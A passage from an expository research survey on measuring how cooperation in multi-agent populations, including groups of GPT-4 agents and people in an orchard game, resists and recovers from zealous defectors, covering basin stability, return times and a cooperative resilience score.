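| Collapse share | Smallest z at which x ends below a stated level | Damage at lower z, and whether cooperation returns |
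| Range of starting points | Share of starting values of x that lead to cooperation | How likely each start is, and how long the change takes |
| Time to collapse or recover | Rounds until x crosses a stated level | How much agents lose in the meantime |
| Level regained | x long after the zealots leave, divided by x before they came | Losses while the zealots were present |

A fall in x can overstate the damage to cooperation among adaptive agents. In the earlier repeated game, tit-for-tat players lowered x by retaliating against zealous defectors, yet every pair of adaptive agents kept cooperating. But x can also hide damage because it doesn't measure who meets whom. If half the adaptive agents cooperate, the mutual cooperation rate is 50% when cooperators meet only one another and zero when they meet only defectors.

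Payoffs can rise as cooperation falls. When one player in El Mir and colleagues' game always defects, stag hunters earn nothing and hare hunters earn 3, so the other players earn 3(1 − x) on average, where x is the fraction of the time they hunt the stag. With the defector at the centre of a star network, the others hunted the stag only 13% of the time and earned 2.6, more than the 1.5 they earned at x = 50%. In the snowdrift game, by contrast, zealous defectors raised cooperation among payoff-following agents without raising those agents' earnings.

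Any measure of loss also depends on the level a group started from. In *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2021) measure resilience as the fraction of its original performance that a group keeps when its environment changes by up to a set amount. They warn that a group that does nothing useful can score highly. Similarly, adaptive agents that already defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma lose no cooperation when zealous defectors arrive.

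### A collapse that a single test would miss

Suppose that all the adaptive agents in the stag hunt cooperate at first, and each chooses whichever action earns more. The payoffs are again R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 0.5 and P = 0. Zealous defectors gradually replace adaptive agents until zealots make up 60% of the population, and then adaptive agents gradually replace the zealots. The agents have time to settle at each step, and the adaptive agents who join also choose whichever action earns more.

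As before, cooperation continues until zealots make up half the population, and beyond that point every adaptive agent defects. As the zealots are then removed, nobody cooperates, so the payoff gap is −0.5 even when no zealots remain, and cooperation does not return.

| Zealous defectors z | x as z rises | Adaptive agents' payoff as z rises | Starting values of x that lead to cooperation | x as z falls again |
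|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | above 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.55 | above 71% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.40 | above 83% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |

At z = 0.3, the adaptive agents' payoff has already fallen by 45% and the population has become easier to tip into defection, but neither x nor the mutual cooperation rate has fallen. A researcher who tested the population only at this z and relied on those two measures might call it fully resilient.

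*Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) defines two measures of this hidden loss. Basin stability is the probability that a randomly drawn starting point leads to a given outcome. The minimal critical shock is the smallest disturbance that can permanently move a population away from that outcome. If all starting values of x are equally likely, basin stability in the example is 50% without zealots and 29% at z = 0.3. The minimal critical shock at z = 0.3 is also 29 percentage points, because cooperation collapses if just over 29% of the adaptive agents defect simultaneously.

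These two figures differ if some starting points are more likely than others. If x always starts between 60% and 100%, with every value equally likely, basin stability at z = 0.3 rises to 71%, but the critical shock is still 29 points. Basin stability also does not always give advance warning. In a predator-prey model, Morr and colleagues found that it dropped suddenly to zero when the state in which both species survive disappeared.

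### Recovery times as a warning

Slower recovery from small disturbances can be a sign that collapse is near. The usual measure is the characteristic return time, the time a small disturbance takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. In the stag hunt above, this measure gives no warning of collapse, because a stray defector returns to cooperation as soon as it reconsiders, however small the advantage of cooperating. If each agent reconsiders once per round on average, the return time is one round at both z = 0 and z = 0.49.

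It is more useful when agents copy one another. The next table applies Cardillo and Masuda's equation, adapted to zealous defectors, to the same game under the Fermi rule at β = 10.

| Zealous defectors z | x | Adaptive agents' payoff | Basin stability | Return time in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 0.85 | 42% | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 98.5% | 0.68 | 30% | 1.6 |
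| 0.25 | 96% | 0.57 | 20% | 2.7 |
| 0.27 | 92% | 0.49 | 13% | 8.8 |
| 0.28 | 0% | 0 | 0% | – |

Just before the collapse, x has fallen by only eight percentage points, but recovery takes almost nine times as long as it does without zealots.

*Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2016) found a similar slowdown in a prisoner's dilemma on a changing network. Newcomers copied the strategy of a successful agent and some of its connections, while other agents left at random. For each setting, the researchers added one defector to a network of cooperators 20,000 times and recorded how often defection died out. As newcomers copied more connections, cooperation remained secure up to a threshold, then became much more likely to collapse. Defectors took longer to die out even before the threshold was reached. This early warning was more reliable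 under strong selection than weak selection.

Cavaliere and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, adding one cooperator to a network of defectors. No setting made a cooperative takeover certain, so cooperation was hard to restore once lost. They defined recovery as the disappearance of all defectors, which cannot happen when some defectors are permanent zealots. A study of zealots should instead record when x returns to a stated level.

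Measuring recovery times also requires a long enough observation period. Cardillo and Masuda found that zealots lengthen the time populations take to settle in the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma. In finite populations, this time can grow exponentially with population size, so researchers who run short simulations may mistake a temporary state for the final one. Morr and colleagues' finite-time basin stability counts only starting points from which the population recovers within a stated time. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) distinguishes the average return time from the longest, which matters if a few starting points lead to very slow recovery.

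Researchers can measure the level to which cooperation recovers by removing whatever disturbed or supported it. *Emergence and resilience of cooperation in the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2007) describes simulations in which a reward for cooperators helped cooperation spread across a lattice. When the researchers switched the reward off, cooperation survived if the cost of cooperating was low. When the cost was medium and the reward had been large, cooperation fell from nearly 100% to about 60%, and in one high-cost case defectors took over completely. Removing zealous cooperators would similarly test whether the cooperation they started can last without them.

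### The cooperative resilience score

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, combine resistance and recovery in a single score. They define cooperative resilience as the ability of a group of people, machines or both to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in response to events that threaten its joint welfare. The calculation has four stages:

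1. Choose variables that measure the group's welfare, such as the amount of a shared resource. Record each one over time, both with the disruption (the performance curve) and without it (the reference curve).
2. For each disruption, note when it starts (tᵢ), when performance is lowest (t_f) and when the recovery period ends (tᵣ). Divide the area under the performance curve by the area under the reference curve, once for the decline (F) and once for the recovery (G). The score for the disruption is

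   J = [tᵢ + F(t_f − tᵢ) + G(tᵣ − t_f)] / tᵣ.

3. Combine the scores of successive disruptions. Two scores J₁ and J₂ become [(J₁ + J₂)/2] × (1 + J₂ − J₁), with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. This rewards groups that cope better the second time.
4. Combine the variables by taking their harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence than an ordinary average. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 give 0.5 instead of 0.8.

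Suppose a disruption starts at step 100, and performance then averages half its reference level for 50 steps and 80% of it for the next 100. The score is (100 + 25 + 80)/250 = 0.82. A score of 1 means the disruption made no difference overall.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested the score in a simulated orchard. Apples regrow according to how many are left on a tree, and a tree disappears once agents eat its last apple. Each agent gains by eating, but the group loses if everyone eats too much. The welfare variables were apples per agent, trees per agent, equality of consumption and hunger. They tested groups of reinforcement learners and groups of agents that used the language model GPT-4.

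In one set of tests, the researchers removed apples up to three times, with each apple having a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed. Scores generally fell as removals became larger or more frequent, especially for the GPT-4 agents, and the learners generally did better. In another set, two bots harvested unsustainably for a limited time. Both groups scored lower the longer the bots stayed, but the GPT-4 agents did better than the learners at all three durations. The GPT-4 agents appeared to adjust their harvesting after the bots left, whereas the learners continued as before.

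The bots resemble temporary zealous defectors, but the score does not measure how much they changed the other agents' cooperation, because the bots ate apples and would have lowered the score even if the other agents had not reacted. The comparison between the two groups is also weak, because the bots arrived at different times and moved at different rates in the two set-ups, and the researchers compared each group with its own undisturbed behaviour.

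### People and language models in the same orchard

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in an orchard game with six trees and room for 64 apples. A bot harvested unsustainably throughout every game. The researchers also removed apples one, two or three times, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of removing each apple, which made nine scenarios. They tested both kinds of group with and without communication. When they could communicate, people talked and the GPT-4 agents exchanged written messages of up to 50 words.

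Human groups were more resilient than GPT-4 groups. Their scores stayed high as the removals became more severe, and communication helped them only slightly. The GPT-4 groups' scores fell sharply in the harder scenarios when they could not communicate. Communication kept their scores up in several intermediate scenarios, but they still did badly when removals were both frequent and large.

GPT-4 groups tended to use up all the apples within 250 steps, so only people played a harder version that lasted 1,000 steps. People who could communicate scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. About 60% of the trees survived but only 25% of the apples, which suggests that people often left the last apple on a tree.

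The size of the human advantage depends on the reference value. In the 2025 study, all groups shared one reference value for each variable, based on the four kinds of group. Suppose one group keeps 40 apples when undisturbed and 30 after a disruption, while another keeps 10 in both cases. Relative to their own undisturbed levels, the first group scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. Relative to a shared reference of 25 apples, they score 1.2 and 0.4. A shared reference therefore also raises the scores of groups that harvest sustainably when undisturbed, which may account for part of the human advantage.

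Every game included exactly one bot, so the study cannot isolate the bot's effect. People and GPT-4 agents went through the scenarios from easiest to hardest, so practice may have offset some of the increasing difficulty. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the gap may differ for current models.

### What one number conceals

The timing of a collapse can determine the score. Suppose cooperation disappears permanently at step 900 of 1,000. If x is the welfare variable, the score is 0.9, because the formula counts the 900 steps before the collapse as perfect performance. The same collapse at step 100 gives a score of 0.1.

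Because the combined score rewards improvement, it can also rank a group higher for doing worse at first. A group that scores 0.4 in one disruption and 0.8 in the next receives a combined score of 0.84, higher than the 0.80 of a group that scores 0.8 both times. The timing of disruptions can also raise the score when a group has not improved. Suppose that disruptions at steps 50 and 250, the times used in the 2024 tests, each halve performance for 100 steps. If time is counted from the start of the game, they score 0.67 and 0.86, and the combined score is 0.91. In the 2024 tests, reinforcement learners scored higher after three mild removals than after two. The researchers attribute this to the reward for improvement, so it is not clear evidence that the learners adapted.

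Groups with similar scores can also differ greatly in how often they collapse. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) trained learners with a reward that combined their own consumption with features of resilient group behaviour. In a larger orchard, these learners scored 0.889 and learners rewarded only for eating scored 0.814, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the learners with the combined reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 games, while those rewarded only for eating did so in 25 of 50.

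Agents can also get high resilience scores by preserving apples but hardly eating any, as happened with some of the reward functions in the 2026 study. The researchers therefore chose a reward function by looking at earnings, last-apple consumption and variation between games as well as the resilience score.

The 2024 formula is the one to use for calculating the score. The 2025 and 2026 papers print F and G as areas, which already include the length of each period, and then multiply them by that length again. With that formula, an undisturbed group would not generally score 1.

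### Choices that change a result

Researchers can add zealots to a population, as in Masuda's model, or replace adaptive agents with them, as in Cardillo and Masuda's simulations. In the payoff-following stag hunt, replacing 60 of 100 cooperators with zealous defectors makes zealots 60% of the population (z = 0.6) and ends cooperation. If the 60 zealots are added to the 100 cooperators instead, z is 0.375 and cooperation survives. Expressing zealots as a share of the population does not remove the difference between the methods when a task requires a fixed number of cooperators. If a hunt needs 80 people, adding 30 zealous defectors leaves 100 possible hunters, but replacing 30 leaves 70.

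Including zealots in a resilience score can make a successful defence against them look like a failure. In the 2025 orchard study, equality of consumption was slightly lower when groups could communicate. The researchers suggest that people and GPT-4 agents may have kept the bot away from the apples. This would lower equality only if the calculation included the bot, in which case restraining the bot lowered the group's resilience score.

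The position of zealots can matter more than their number. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents based on language models that tried to agree on a word. Some were zealots that always used a rival word. The critical mass was the smallest share of zealots that overturned the established word in half of 200 runs. On the network with the largest hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when zealots occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. These percentages do not carry over to cooperation games, because choosing a word is not a cooperation dilemma, but a study that tests only random placement could badly underestimate fragility.

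Population size can change the effect of placement. When *NetworkGames* gave the best-connected agents a self-interested "rational" personality, average cooperation was 28% in a network of 50 agents and 39% in one of 300. Both averages include those best-connected agents.

How long zealots stay, and what happens to them afterwards, can decide whether cooperation recovers. Suppose zealous defectors suddenly replace 60 of the 100 cooperators in the payoff-following stag hunt. After half a round, about 61% of the other 40 still cooperate. If the 60 zealots leave at that point, cooperating again earns the higher payoff among the remaining 40, and cooperation recovers completely. If the zealots instead stay and become adaptive, only 24% of all 100 agents are cooperating at that point, and cooperation continues to collapse. After about 0.7 rounds, fewer than half of the 40 still cooperate, and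 removing the zealots no longer restores cooperation.

El Mir and colleagues also tested a deceiver that defected, by hunting hares, in only half the rounds. The others hunted the stag 61% of the time, compared with 50% when the deceiver always defected. Their cooperation fell gradually, from 97% in the first round to 48% in the fifth, instead of dropping sharply after the first defection.

Finally, the effect of a zealot depends on what it replaces. Researchers usually compare it with an ordinary adaptive agent. On a lattice, they could also compare it with an empty site, but empty sites can themselves raise cooperation, as in the simulations described earlier. A zealous cooperator could therefore look more harmful when compared with an empty site than with an ordinary agent.

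### What a study should report

- The numbers of zealots and adaptive agents, whether the zealots were added or replaced others, and what the adaptive agents knew about them. In anonymous repeated games, uncertainty about the number of zealots can matter more than their share.
- The adaptive agents' cooperation rate, mutual cooperation rate and payoff, each with and without zealots.
- Results for several values of z, starting from both high and low cooperation, and with z falling as well as rising.
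- The definition of collapse and the share of runs that collapsed. An average x of 50% can mean that half the runs ended in full cooperation and half in none.
- Where the zealots stood, when they arrived and left, and who or what replaced them.
- The length of the observation period, the time to collapse or recover, and the level of x long after the zealots left.
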